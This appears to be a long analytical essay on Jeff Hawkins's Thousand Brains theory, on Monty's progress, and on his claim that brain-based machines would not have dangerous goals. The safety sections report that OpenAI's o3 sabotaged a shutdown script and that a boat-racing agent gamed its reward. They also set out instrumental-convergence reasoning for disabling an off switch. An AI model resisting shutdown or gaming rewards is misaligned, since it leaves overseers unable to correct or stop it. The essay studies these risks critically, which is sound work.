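In the early months, the clearest progress was on the platform. In March 2026 the team demonstrated Monty running in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that was replacing Habitat. The Thousand Brains Project's *London Retreat Demos* (2026) also covers simpler configuration files and an interactive tool for building experiments. These changes should help outsiders, some of whom had reported crashes after installing updates. A physics simulator could make it easier to test actions such as pushing and lifting.

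The project's community was active but small. In early February 2026, most of the recent threads on its forum had fewer than 150 views. Some members were trying to build things with Monty. In *Design of Final-Year Undergraduate Project with the Inclusion of the TBP!*, a student describes plans for a robot gripper guided by a fixed stereo camera.

Another user tested Monty on rotated characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwriting from many alphabets, and it did badly. The set-up may be the cause, since a respondent in *Why is Monty showing poor rotation robustness in Omniglot tests* questions several of the user's settings, including one for rotation that doesn't seem to exist in the standard code. A real weakness with rotation would be surprising, given Monty's results with rotated household objects. The case also shows how hard it can be for an outsider to run a fair test. Monty needs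 such tests because its published results come from the team that built it.

New capabilities were harder to demonstrate. In January 2026, the Thousand Brains Project team debated whether to publish a paper on composite objects or spend the time developing Monty further (*Brainstorming How to Demonstrate Benefits of Compositional Models*, 2026). The team was also still discussing which examples would best show the benefits of compositional models.

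The Thousand Brains Project's February talk, *A Thousand Brains on a Thousand Chips* (2026), looks much further ahead, to a system with 200,000 learning modules, about as many as the human neocortex has columns. It introduces Montyll, a variant of Monty that uses HTM networks, and considers which chips could run it at that size. Graphics chips work best when they apply the same weights to many inputs, but each Montyll module has its own weights and input. A graphics chip would spend much of its time fetching weights from memory, so the talk also considers chips that calculate inside the memory. Storage would also be a problem, because the system would need 800 billion values if each module held as much as Monty did after learning the 77 household objects.

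## Is Hawkins right about the limits of deep learning?

Hawkins is right that today's AI systems need far more data than people do and mostly stop learning once they are in use. But he was wrong to expect deep learning to stay limited to narrow tasks, and there is little evidence that copying the neocortex is a better route to general intelligence.

### What Hawkins says a machine needs

In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins argues that deep networks succeed by avoiding the problem of how to represent knowledge. Early AI researchers tried to write knowledge down as rules. They might write a rule that pressing the top of a stapler pushes out a staple, but the computer would then need definitions of "top" and "staple", and more rules for when the stapler jams. Hawkins thinks the brain learns something like a tiny working copy of the stapler and imagines pressing it to see what happens. A network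 that labels pictures has no such model. It can match a new picture to earlier ones labelled "cat" without having learned that cats purr or have lungs.

He lists four things that any intelligent machine must do:

- **Learn continuously.** The world keeps changing, so a machine's model of it has to keep changing too.
- **Learn through movement.** Nobody can sense a whole house at once, so learning its layout means walking through it. Moving through a website counts too.
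- **Use many models.** If each part of the system learns its own models, designers can easily add new senses or put the system in a different body.
- **Store knowledge in reference frames.** A chess program has one, the board, but its 64 squares are useless for learning the shape of a stapler.

Hawkins argues that current systems lack these properties, that general intelligence requires them, and that the neocortex is the best guide to building them. Any one of these claims could be true without the others.

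### Do today's systems keep learning?

The evidence for Hawkins is strongest on continual learning. Catastrophic forgetting still affects language models, and developers usually fix their weights before release.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues trained a model to write its own study notes about a new passage and then update its weights from them. Without seeing the passage again, the model answered 47% of questions about it correctly, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passage alone. But as the model learned more passages, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

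Forgetting is a problem for deep networks, but how much a model forgets depends on how it learns. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training rewards the good ones, with training a model to copy example answers. When both methods taught a new task equally well, reinforcement learning did less damage to the model's other abilities.

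Language models can also learn without changing their weights, by using information in their prompt. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book and other materials for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model learned to translate about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. This kind of learning is fast and doesn't erase what the model learned before, but it lasts only as long as the material stays in the prompt. Software can save notes for later, but the model has to reread them each time.

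### Do they learn through movement?

Hawkins counts trying out a new app as movement, because each action reveals something new. By that standard, many AI agents already learn through movement. A coding agent trained by reinforcement learning runs a program, sees what fails and changes the code.

Such agents can now do very large jobs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to convert about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

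In an early 2025 episode of The Jim Rutt Show, *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*, Clay doubted that deep networks could master physical skills. She pointed out that standard training assumes independent examples, which a developer can shuffle and show to the network repeatedly. A moving system can't collect its data that way, because each action affects what it senses next. The problem is real, but reinforcement learning researchers have long partly solved it by storing past experiences and replaying them in random order.

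Robots have since improved. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) reports that a humanoid robot running Google DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Artificial Analysis tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026). The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

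Hawkins's own test is harder, with robots building a habitat on Mars, where they would have to improvise repairs and change the design when something went wrong. Packing car parts is closer to painting cars on an assembly line, his example of a job that needs no general intelligence. The new results show that deep networks can control a body, but not that they can cope with a place as unfamiliar as Mars.

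### How much data do they need?

As another test, the host, Jim Rutt, asked whether an AI system could learn to drive from only what an ordinary 17-year-old has seen of driving, plus two weeks of practice. Clay said she saw no way for deep networks to do it. Driverless taxis that use deep learning already carry passengers in American cities, but they learned from far more driving than any teenager has seen.

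The gap is easier to measure for language. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. That is over 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many as the child hears.

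The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a child also learns by seeing and touching, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution. The model learns about far more subjects, too. But even a child who learned only a small fraction of what the model knows would have learned much more per word.

### Do deep networks have models of the world?

Hawkins says that performance can't prove intelligence, and that "the only sure way to tell is by looking inside". Researchers have done this with language models, often using a method called a linear probe. They record the model's internal activity, *h*, as it reads a word such as "Rome", and fit a simple formula:

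estimated latitude and longitude = *W* × *h* + *b*

The researchers choose *W* and *b* to fit some places, then test the formula on others. If it works on the new places, the model's activity contains a kind of map. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) reports such maps in Meta's Llama 2 models. The models had learned the rough locations of places from text alone.

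A probe can find information that a model never uses, so a stronger test is to change the activity and see whether the model's output changes. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. They could read the position of the pieces from its activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position.

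Some of these structures resemble the brain's. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. Parts of the model's activity responded to particular positions along the line, much as place cells respond to particular places in a room. The model compared its position with the line's width to determine whether the next word would fit. This is a simple reference frame with one dimension and one purpose, whereas Hawkins wants frames that work for any object.

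Other networks perform well without an accurate model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan. One gave nearly perfect directions, but the street map implied by its answers included roads that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67%, although a driver with an accurate map could have found another route.

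Hawkins's book came out before these experiments. In early 2025 he still described mainstream AI as mostly statistical and said that, as far as he knew, none of it stored knowledge in reference frames. Clay added that people learn about the world before they learn language, so they can connect words to what they have seen and touched, while language models start with text.

She is right about that difference, but a model can still learn a good deal from text. Nicolò Fusi, an AI researcher at Microsoft, told Microsoft Research that reading can teach a model that a cup falls off a table when someone knocks it. Hawkins acknowledged to Lex Fridman in 2021 that people can learn some things from books. The experiments show that deep networks can form useful models of the world but don't always do so, even when their answers look right.

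### Shape and texture

Image networks have also become less prone to a well-known weakness, recognizing objects by texture rather than shape. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People nearly always named the shape, while the networks usually named the texture. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues reported that a much larger network chose the shape 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people.

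In August 2026, Hawkins and colleagues wrote that efficient learning, continual learning and recognising symmetry were major challenges for deep learning. They cited studies from 1989 to 2024, which provide little evidence about the newest systems.

One of those studies gives Hawkins only partial support. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) found that most of the networks tested did much worse than people, but Gemini 1.5 did very well. Gemini is also a deep network, so the problem isn't inherent to deep networks.

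### Are the four properties necessary?

In 2021, Hawkins said people didn't consider AI intelligent mainly because each system could do only one thing. A program that played Go couldn't drive a car or write software. That objection is out of date, because a single language model can now write programs, translate, analyse pictures and solve mathematical problems.

The mathematics includes major discoveries. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as Understanding AI (November 2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The same month, a startup using another Anthropic model proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing, which Scott Aaronson (November 2026) described in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*

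Hawkins can reply that intelligence depends on how a system learns, not on what it achieves. That reply makes the four properties part of his definition of intelligence, so no achievement could prove him wrong. But he also predicted that deep learning would not lead to flexible, general-purpose machines. That prediction has already failed for much of the work people do on computers, though it could still turn out to be right about machines that must learn for months or years in unfamiliar physical surroundings.

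The argument for many models looks weaker than the argument for continual learning. Subutai Ahmad told Microsoft Research that a transformer produces each word from a single internal representation, while the brain has thousands working in parallel. Hawkins thinks having many models makes it easier to combine different senses. But current AI systems already combine text, pictures and sound in one network, so combining them doesn't require thousands of separate models.

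Hawkins also expected general-purpose AI to replace specialised systems, as general-purpose computers replaced most custom machines. When many people use one design, they all have a reason to improve it, and it gets cheaper. This has largely happened with the transformer, a form of deep learning, which he considered too inflexible.

### Should AI copy the brain?

The best-known argument against copying the brain comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton observed that AI researchers often build their own ideas about thinking into a system, which helps at first, but general methods that can use more computation eventually perform better. Chess programs that searched through huge numbers of moves beat those built around human strategy, and speech and image recognition developed in a similar way.

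Hawkins could answer that a cortical column is itself a general method. If Mountcastle was right, the human neocortex grew by repeating one circuit, which is a way of adding computation. This is a good reply to the idea that brain-based AI must depend on hand-written knowledge, but it doesn't show that the circuit would improve as quickly as a transformer as it gets larger. Monty, whose engineers built in the geometry of three-dimensional space, has not been tested this way.

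The brain's low energy use is a better reason to study it. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so in 20 years it uses roughly 3.5 megawatt-hours. Meta reported that it trained its largest Llama 3.1 model for 30.84 million hours of chip time, on chips that draw up to 700 watts:

30.84 million hours × 700 watts ≈ 21,600 megawatt-hours

That is about 6,000 times as much energy as the brain uses in 20 years. But millions of people can share one trained model, while every person has to learn from the beginning.

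The brain produces intelligence using very little power, but it is unclear which of its features make this possible. Reference frames may matter less than sparse activity or keeping memory and computation in the same place. Numenta has made deep networks faster with sparsity alone. Monty needed far less computation to train than a transformer did, but the comparison covered only recognising household objects.

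Copying the neocortex in particular is harder to justify. The blogger Sean Pedersen points out that crows and octopuses are intelligent but have no cortical columns, and suggests looking for what all intelligent animals have in common. Hawkins recognises that these animals behave in complex ways, and thinks they almost certainly have reference frames too, perhaps produced by different cells. If so, reference frames might be necessary for intelligence even though cortical columns are not. He also says that a machine can implement the four properties differently from a brain.

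### How have his forecasts turned out?

Hawkins has been making forecasts about brain-based AI for more than twenty years:

| Date | Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Useful prototypes within a few years and, he hoped, intelligent machines among the hottest fields within ten | Numenta had working prototypes within a few years. AI was a hot field by 2014, but because of deep learning. |
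| 2014 | Researchers would finish working out the neocortex in less than five years | Wrong. In 2021 Hawkins wrote that a complete theory was still far off. |
| 2021 | Deep learning would not lead to general intelligence, and AI with the four properties would dominate later this century | Deep learning has become far more general than he expected. The long-term forecast is still open. |
| 2025 | Brain-based AI would not take 20 years to become practical | Still open. Monty's published tests cover only single objects that don't move. |

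Hawkins's 2014 forecast was probably about understanding the neocortex rather than building thinking computers. Jurvetson (2014), in *Reverse engineering the neural cortex*, quotes him as saying, "We're going to finish this off in less than five years, I believe," just after he had talked about how much scientists still had to learn about biology. The headline of 33rd Square's *Jeff Hawkins Makes A Bold AI Claim* (2014) described the forecast as thinking computers in five years. Neither goal was met in that time.

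Hawkins told Rutt that he feels as sure about brain-based AI as he once did about mobile computing. Long before smartphones, he told conferences that billions of people would own pocket computers, until a colleague asked him to stop because it sounded foolish. The prediction came true, but he was also confident about the neocortex in 2014, so his confidence is not a reliable guide to when brain-based AI will arrive.

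### Who agrees with him?

Hawkins doesn't reject current AI altogether. In a Numenta interview quoted in the forum thread *Seeking a Jeff Hawkins quote*, he said he wasn't against "more limited forms of AI, such as ChatGPT", and that Numenta helped make such models cheaper to run. But he expected truly intelligent machines to work like the brain.

Several prominent researchers share Hawkins's doubts about language models. BBC Radio 4's *Are Large Language Models a Dead End?* (2026) featured him alongside Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist who considers language models a hack. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has warned that the industry's focus on them could hold back the development of machines that understand the physical world (NYU, 2026). Sutton has criticised language models because they don't learn from the consequences of their actions.

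Not all of these researchers want to copy the neocortex. Sutton, for example, favours reinforcement learning. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, came closer to Hawkins when he argued that networks need a better way to represent location. He proposed "capsules", groups of units that represent an object's parts and their positions, but Hawkins acknowledges that capsules have not been widely adopted.

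LeCun wants to keep deep learning but train networks to predict a summary of what will happen next in a video, instead of every pixel. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *V-JEPA 2* by training a network on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of video from robots. The network could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in laboratories it had never seen. It predicts the results of movement, as Hawkins says an intelligent machine must, but it learns by backpropagation and has no cortical columns.

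## Would a machine without the old brain lack dangerous goals?

Hawkins doesn't think a machine built on the principles of the neocortex would threaten human survival unless someone designed it to. He argues that intelligence and motivation come from different parts of the brain, so engineers can copy one without the other. The evidence partly supports that separation. But a useful machine still needs goals, and his argument doesn't show how to choose safe ones.

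### The argument

Hawkins makes his case in chapters 10 and 11 of *A Thousand Brains*. It has five steps:

1. Hunger, fear, aggression and the wish to survive come from the old brain, his name for the brain outside the neocortex.
2. The neocortex learns a model of the world, and the model has no goals.
3. Intelligence is the ability to learn such a model, so engineers can copy the neocortex and leave the drives out.
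4. Goals don't appear by themselves, so the machine will have only the goals its designers give it.
5. Designers have no reason to choose dangerous goals, and they can build in safe behaviour.

He supports the second step by comparing the neocortex to a map. People can use a map for good or ill, but "a map has no motivations on its own." He also imagines a conversation inside a hungry animal, in which the old brain asks for food. The neocortex calmly reports two places that had food before, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. The old brain associates tigers with danger, so it releases chemicals that in effect tell the neocortex to drop the plan to cross the field.

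Hawkins accepts that a useful machine needs some substitute for the old brain. Robots sent to build on Mars, for example, would need something to make them work rather than sit idle. He also expects designers to add safeguards, which he compares to a car that brakes for an obstacle even when the driver doesn't.

Hawkins then considers goal misalignment, in which a machine pursues a harmful goal and people can't stop it. He thinks this would require two unlikely things. The machine would have to accept its first instruction but ignore later ones, and control enough resources to defeat every attempt to stop it. Control on that scale would mean running most of the world's communications, production and transport, or being able to blackmail people with something like nuclear weapons. He says society already guards against people gaining such power, for example by requiring more than one person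 to launch a nuclear missile.

### Who chooses the goals?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like designs, agrees with much of Hawkins's account of the brain. But in a 2021 review of the book, he argued that the fourth and fifth steps skip the hardest part of the problem. If a machine has only the goals its designers give it, someone has to write those goals in a form it can use.

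Byrnes calls the substitute for the old brain a "judge". An artificial neocortex proposes plans, and the judge approves or rejects them. The judge can't be another intelligent system that understands the world, because that system would need goals of its own. Byrnes therefore assumes the judge will be a fairly simple program and asks what code would make a robot want to build a Mars colony.

Such a program also has to value steps that it doesn't understand. The colony needs a machine to make oxygen, the machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant. The judge doesn't know what a lubricant is, so it has to learn that the idea is worth pursuing by working backwards from the colony. Reinforcement learning often uses a rule like this:

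value of a step = γ × value of the step it leads to

Here γ is a number slightly below 1, which makes distant results count for less. If the colony is worth 100 and γ is 0.9, the oxygen machine is worth 90, the gear 81 and the lubricant about 73.

This can go wrong in two ways. First, the designers' code may not describe what they want. Byrnes gives the example of a machine that runs a company and whose only goal is a higher share price. It does well at first, but later learns that it could raise the price further by hacking the stock exchange. Second, the learned values can drift away from the code. Byrnes's example is Hawkins himself, whose book includes a section on how the neocortex can thwart the old brain. Evolution gave people a sex drive because it led to children, but people invented contraception.

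Byrnes doesn't say these failures are certain. He accepts that the judge could be a trained neural network instead of hand-written code, but then its designers would have to find examples that teach it which plans are acceptable. He also argues that automatic brakes work partly because the car isn't trying to defeat them. A simple safeguard on a highly intelligent machine would likewise be reliable only if the machine had no reason to get around it, which depends on its goals.

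Designers could avoid some of these problems by building machines that only answer questions and leave people to decide what to do. These machines would still need something to direct their learning, since a machine in a forest could spend its time modelling insects, clouds or dirt. Byrnes once favoured this approach but became less hopeful about it. He suspects that a system needs rewards to learn which ways of thinking solve hard problems, and he expects people to want robots anyway. Hawkins's Mars builders, for example, would have to act for themselves.

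### Why would a machine ignore a new instruction?

Hawkins asks why anyone would design a machine to obey one instruction and ignore the next. The usual reply is that a machine could behave this way without being designed to. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that machines built for very different goals would tend to protect themselves and gather resources, because both help with almost any task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea under the name "instrumental convergence". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrates it with a robot that has to fetch coffee and can't do so if someone switches it off.

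A simple calculation shows the reasoning. Suppose the robot will succeed with probability *s* if nobody interferes, and there is a probability *q* that someone will stop it. Disabling the off switch prevents this but lowers the chance of success by *c*, perhaps because it takes time:

leave the switch alone: (1 − *q*) × *s*

disable the switch: *s* − *c*

If *s* is 0.9, *q* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.02, the robot has an 81% chance of success if it leaves the switch alone and an 88% chance if it disables it. The calculation includes no fear of death. The numbers would be the same if *q* were the probability that someone will tell the robot to fetch tea instead, because the robot compares the plans only by how likely each is to produce coffee.

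Hawkins found this hard to believe. At a Numenta research meeting about Russell's book *Human Compatible*, he said that he might pursue something aggressively too, but would stop if someone asked him to. Subutai Ahmad pointed out that a machine that obeyed anyone who spoke to it would also be dangerous. Byrnes replied to Hawkins on Numenta's forum that a machine would follow a new goal once it had one, but the danger is that it might act earlier to prevent the change. He compared the machine to a novelist halfway through a masterpiece, who would refuse brain surgery that removed the desire to write.

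A person usually stops when asked because people have many goals, including getting on with others. Designers could try to give a machine a goal that makes it stop when asked, but the obvious ways of doing this have problems. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues considered a machine that is rewarded for its task until someone presses a shutdown button, and for shutting down afterwards. If the task brings more reward, the machine has a reason to keep people away from the button, and if shutting down brings more, it has a reason to get the button pressed.

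Russell's own proposal is to make the machine uncertain about what people want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues worked this out in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Suppose a machine thinks its plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 20% chance of costing the owner 20:

act at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

let the owner decide: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The machine does better by leaving the switch alone, because the owner will stop the plan if it is harmful. This advantage disappears if the machine is certain that its plan is good, and it shrinks if the owner often makes mistakes. So Hawkins is right that a machine with goals doesn't have to resist people. But this result depends on giving the machine a carefully chosen goal, which leaving out the old brain doesn't do.

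Some members of Numenta's forum answered that a truly intelligent machine would understand the world too well to pursue one goal at any cost. Hawkins's map analogy counts against this reply. If a model of the world has no goals, making it more accurate won't make the machine's goals less harmful. The machine could use the model to predict exactly what people would object to, but the model wouldn't give it a reason to care.

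Hawkins's second condition, that the machine must be able to resist being stopped, is more convincing. A coffee robot that wants to keep running might still be unable to prevent its owner from switching it off. A forum reply in *My "Thousand Brains" book review* adds that a rogue machine would face government agencies with their own AI, and that other AI systems would treat it as a threat. This opposition would limit the danger from a single machine if the other systems noticed in time and didn't have similar faults.

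The instrumental argument applies only to a machine that plans ahead, knows that someone can switch it off and cares about the results of its actions. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, a forum page about Byrnes's updated series, summarizes his current view. He thinks instrumental convergence isn't inevitable but becomes likely in sufficiently capable systems that learn by reinforcement and care about consequences.

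### What Hawkins told Sam Harris

The podcaster Sam Harris pressed Hawkins on these questions in a 2021 conversation, which the blog post *Nothing to worry about in AGI* describes. Harris argued that machines might think so much faster than people that their designers would no longer understand them. He thought there must be countless ways to create danger by accident, even with good intentions.

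Hawkins agreed that there were risks, but not that they were existential. He said people who feared for human survival didn't understand what intelligence is, and were confusing an intelligent machine with the way humans have treated animals and one another. He said a brain-based machine would be more like a smart computer, "unless we put some bad things in it." He added that people could also make bad cars but don't.

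That answer deals with designers who mean harm, but Harris had asked about accidents. The comparison with cars doesn't help much either. Manufacturers sold cars without seat belts for decades, and American law didn't require belts in new cars until 1968, after many deaths. Engineers could learn from those accidents because no single one threatened everyone. Hawkins did tell Harris that he worried about doing something stupid and thought about it a lot.

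### Is the old brain really separate?

Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen criticise the idea of an old brain beneath a new one in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (2020). They argue that evolution didn't add a neocortex on top of a finished reptile brain. All vertebrates have the same main brain divisions, which changed in different ways in different groups. Reptiles and birds have a structure called the pallium, which shares its origin with the mammalian neocortex. The human neocortex grew greatly, but so did parts of what Hawkins calls the old brain, such as the cerebellum.

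This is a sound objection to Hawkins's history, but his safety argument doesn't depend on which part is older. It requires only that one system learns about the world and another supplies the basic drives. Byrnes defends a similar division but draws the line elsewhere. He puts the neocortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala and much of the cerebellum in the learning system, which is steered by the hypothalamus and brainstem, the parts that control basic needs such as hunger. On this view, Hawkins's old brain includes a good deal of the learning system.

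Animal experiments support the claim that basic drives don't need a neocortex. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp showed that electrically stimulating areas beneath it can produce fear, rage and eager searching. In 1994 he and his colleagues reported that young rats whose neocortex had been removed soon after birth still played together.

But the neocortex also helps people and animals value options and choose between them, so it supplies more than a neutral map. The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the neocortex above the eyes. They did well on intelligence tests but made disastrous choices about money and work, or couldn't decide at all. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from a nearby area while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. Some neurons fired according to how much the monkey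 valued the juice it chose, whichever juice that was.

Goals also affect how the neocortex represents objects. In a 2021 brain-scanning experiment, Giuseppe Castegnetti and colleagues asked people to imagine using objects to anchor a boat or start a fire. Activity in several cortical areas reflected how useful each object was for the current goal, not just what the object was. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) proposes more broadly that much of thinking starts from a goal and that people choose actions because they expect them to achieve it. This is a theory of how the brain is organised, so it is weaker evidence than the scans.

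None of this shows that the neocortex creates basic drives by itself. Damasio's patients may have lost the connection between their options and emotional signals from elsewhere, which would fit Hawkins's account. But the results do suggest that once those signals arrive, the neocortex learns what is valuable and stores some of what it learns. If all cortical columns work alike, as Hawkins believes, an artificial neocortex that received rewards would probably do the same. Some of its goals would then be stored in the artificial neocortex itself, not only in a separate part that engineers could inspect or replace.

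### Where do Monty's goals come from?

Monty's learning modules already produce goals. In the published tests, these were positions from which a sensor could tell two objects apart. The engineers set the final goal, which was to identify the object, and Monty could affect only where its sensor went.

The project plans to extend this to actions. In a reply in the forum thread *Modelling goal-defined behavior through model-based policy recursion*, the team says that every learning module can generate goal states from the objects it models. To make coffee, a module that models the day's plan might call on one that models the kitchen, which calls on others that model the coffee machine and its power button. The team doesn't expect any single part of the brain to do this kind of planning.

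This is consistent with the map analogy if the modules generate only intermediate goals, because a map can help someone choose a route. But a chain of intermediate goals needs a starting point. *The Thousand Brains Project* traces the chain back to "an innate requirement" and doesn't explain how designers should choose one. The paper also describes plans to add reinforcement learning, which would bring in the learned values that Byrnes worries about. Safety isn't among the paper's core principles.

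Viviane Clay gives the project's fullest statement on safety in the forum thread *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*. Much of it concerns misuse and the concentration of power. She also argues that open code lets outsiders find faults, and that publishing research meetings early gives safety researchers and policymakers time to prepare. She says that Monty's reasoning is easy to follow in its present form, and that this makes it easier to add safeguards. She doesn't discuss how a more capable version would get its final goals.

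She is right that transparency is an advantage. An engineer can read a Monty goal state as an object in a particular position, which is much easier than finding a goal among the billions of weights in a language model. It is less clear that engineers could still read the goals if they were abstract, or if the team replaced Monty's explicit models with networks of simulated neurons.

A critic in the same thread argued that if Monty is to become infrastructure, the project has to decide what that infrastructure is for. A member who supported the open approach suggested a working group to steer the technology's alignment. On Numenta's older forum, a post in *Politics in AI Research* describes a call for the company to publish ethical principles and commit its researchers to them.

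Clay says there is still time, since Monty is nowhere near replacing anyone's job. Byrnes would use that time to study how the brain's steering system works, before anyone finishes an artificial neocortex. He points out that Enrico Fermi worked out how to control a nuclear reactor before he built one. A forum member objected that people can't plan for dangers they have never experienced. Byrnes replied that such planning only has to be better than none.

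### What have machines without evolved drives done?

Language models have no old brain and did not evolve hunger or fear, yet some have resisted being shut down. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, gave OpenAI's o3 a series of mathematics problems and warned it that a script would soon shut it down. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the script despite instructions to allow the shutdown. It may have been trying to finish the problems rather than to survive, but the instrumental argument predicts that a machine will resist shutdown for that reason.

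Training can also produce behaviour that nobody wanted. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a program trained by reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the program steered its boat in circles through a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. The boat crashed into others and caught fire, but the program scored about 20% more on average than human players.

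These results count against the fourth step of Hawkins's argument. The researchers chose points as the reward, but nobody told the program to abandon the race. A machine can therefore acquire an unwanted goal without an old brain and without anyone deliberately installing it.

The o3 and boat examples are weaker evidence about how a cortical design would behave. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people who want to live and machines that refuse to die, so o3 may have learned some of its resistance there. Human writing can't explain the boat's behaviour, because its program wasn't trained on text, but a racing game is much simpler than the world a brain-based robot would face. Language models also store knowledge and habits of behaviour in the same weights, whereas Monty keeps its object models separate from its goal states. Monty doesn't yet use reinforcement learning,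 so it has no reward to pursue. If the team adds it as planned, Monty could also learn to pursue whatever earns a reward instead of what its designers intended.

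## Could brain-based machines be dangerous in other ways?

Besides his argument about goals, Hawkins argues that machines can't become so intelligent, so quickly, that people lose control of them. He accepts that machines could be dangerous if they copied themselves, people misused them, or someone gave them human-like drives.

### Why Hawkins rejects an intelligence explosion

In an intelligence explosion, machines design better machines, which design better ones still, and each generation arrives sooner than the last. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before:

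12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

Any number of generations would then fit into two years. But if each generation took at least two months to build and test, there could be at most six a year.

Hawkins's objection implies that there is such a minimum. In *A Thousand Brains*, he accepts that an artificial neocortex made of silicon might think a million times faster than a person, but it would still have to learn about the world, which usually means acting in it. To find out how common planets are around other stars, astronomers had to build a new type of telescope and collect data for years. Machines could also read neuroscience papers and debate theories at great speed, but they would still have to wait for experimenters to train rats.

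Computer engineers describe this effect with a formula called Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

Here *p* is the share of the work that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster that share gets. If thinking takes up half of a research project and becomes a million times faster, the whole project goes only about twice as fast. If thinking takes up 99% of it, the project goes about 100 times as fast.

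Hawkins also doubts that a much bigger brain would bring superpowers. V1 can be twice as large in one person as in another, and the person with the larger V1 sees finer detail but has no new ability. He accepts that a machine with more cortical regions could understand the world more deeply than people do. He thinks people could still follow its discoveries, just as he can understand Einstein's even though he couldn't have made them. But Einstein published his reasoning and made his discoveries over many years. People would find it much harder to keep up with a machine that made thousands of discoveries a day.

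### Copies and software

Hawkins weakens his own argument by pointing out that people could clone intelligent machines. A robot might take years to learn construction, but its makers could then copy what it had learned to a dozen identical robots. The amount of data need not be an obstacle. The 200,000-module version of Monty that the Thousand Brains Project has discussed would store about 800 billion values, or 3.2 terabytes at four bytes each. A 10-gigabit connection could carry that in about 43 minutes.

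Copies could also learn different things at the same time. A thousand robots that each practised for a day would gather a thousand days of experience, although combining it would be harder than copying one robot. Monty's design might help, because adding a model of a new object leaves its other models unchanged. But if two robots had learned the same mug separately, the software would first have to line up their models of it.

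Working in parallel doesn't make any single experiment faster, so Hawkins is right about research that has to wait for a rat to learn or a telescope to collect light. He makes an exception for mathematics, where he says machines could work on some problems a million times faster than people. Recent proofs by AI show how much progress is possible in mathematics without physical experiments.

Software is a more important exception, because AI research is mostly software research. Its experiments need chips, electricity and time, but they run on computers. An intelligence explosion could start with machines that are better than people only at this kind of work.

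Hawkins also argues that no machine could surpass people at everything, because human skills are too numerous and knowledge keeps changing. If scientists discovered a new means of communication by experiment, they would know about it before any machine did. He allows one exception, a world in which machines have replaced all the scientists and other experts, but that is close to what people who expect an intelligence explosion have in mind. A machine could also be dangerous without surpassing people at everything. It might be enough to surpass them at writing software, breaking into computers and persuading people.

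### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. They looked at the performance of released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises their main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

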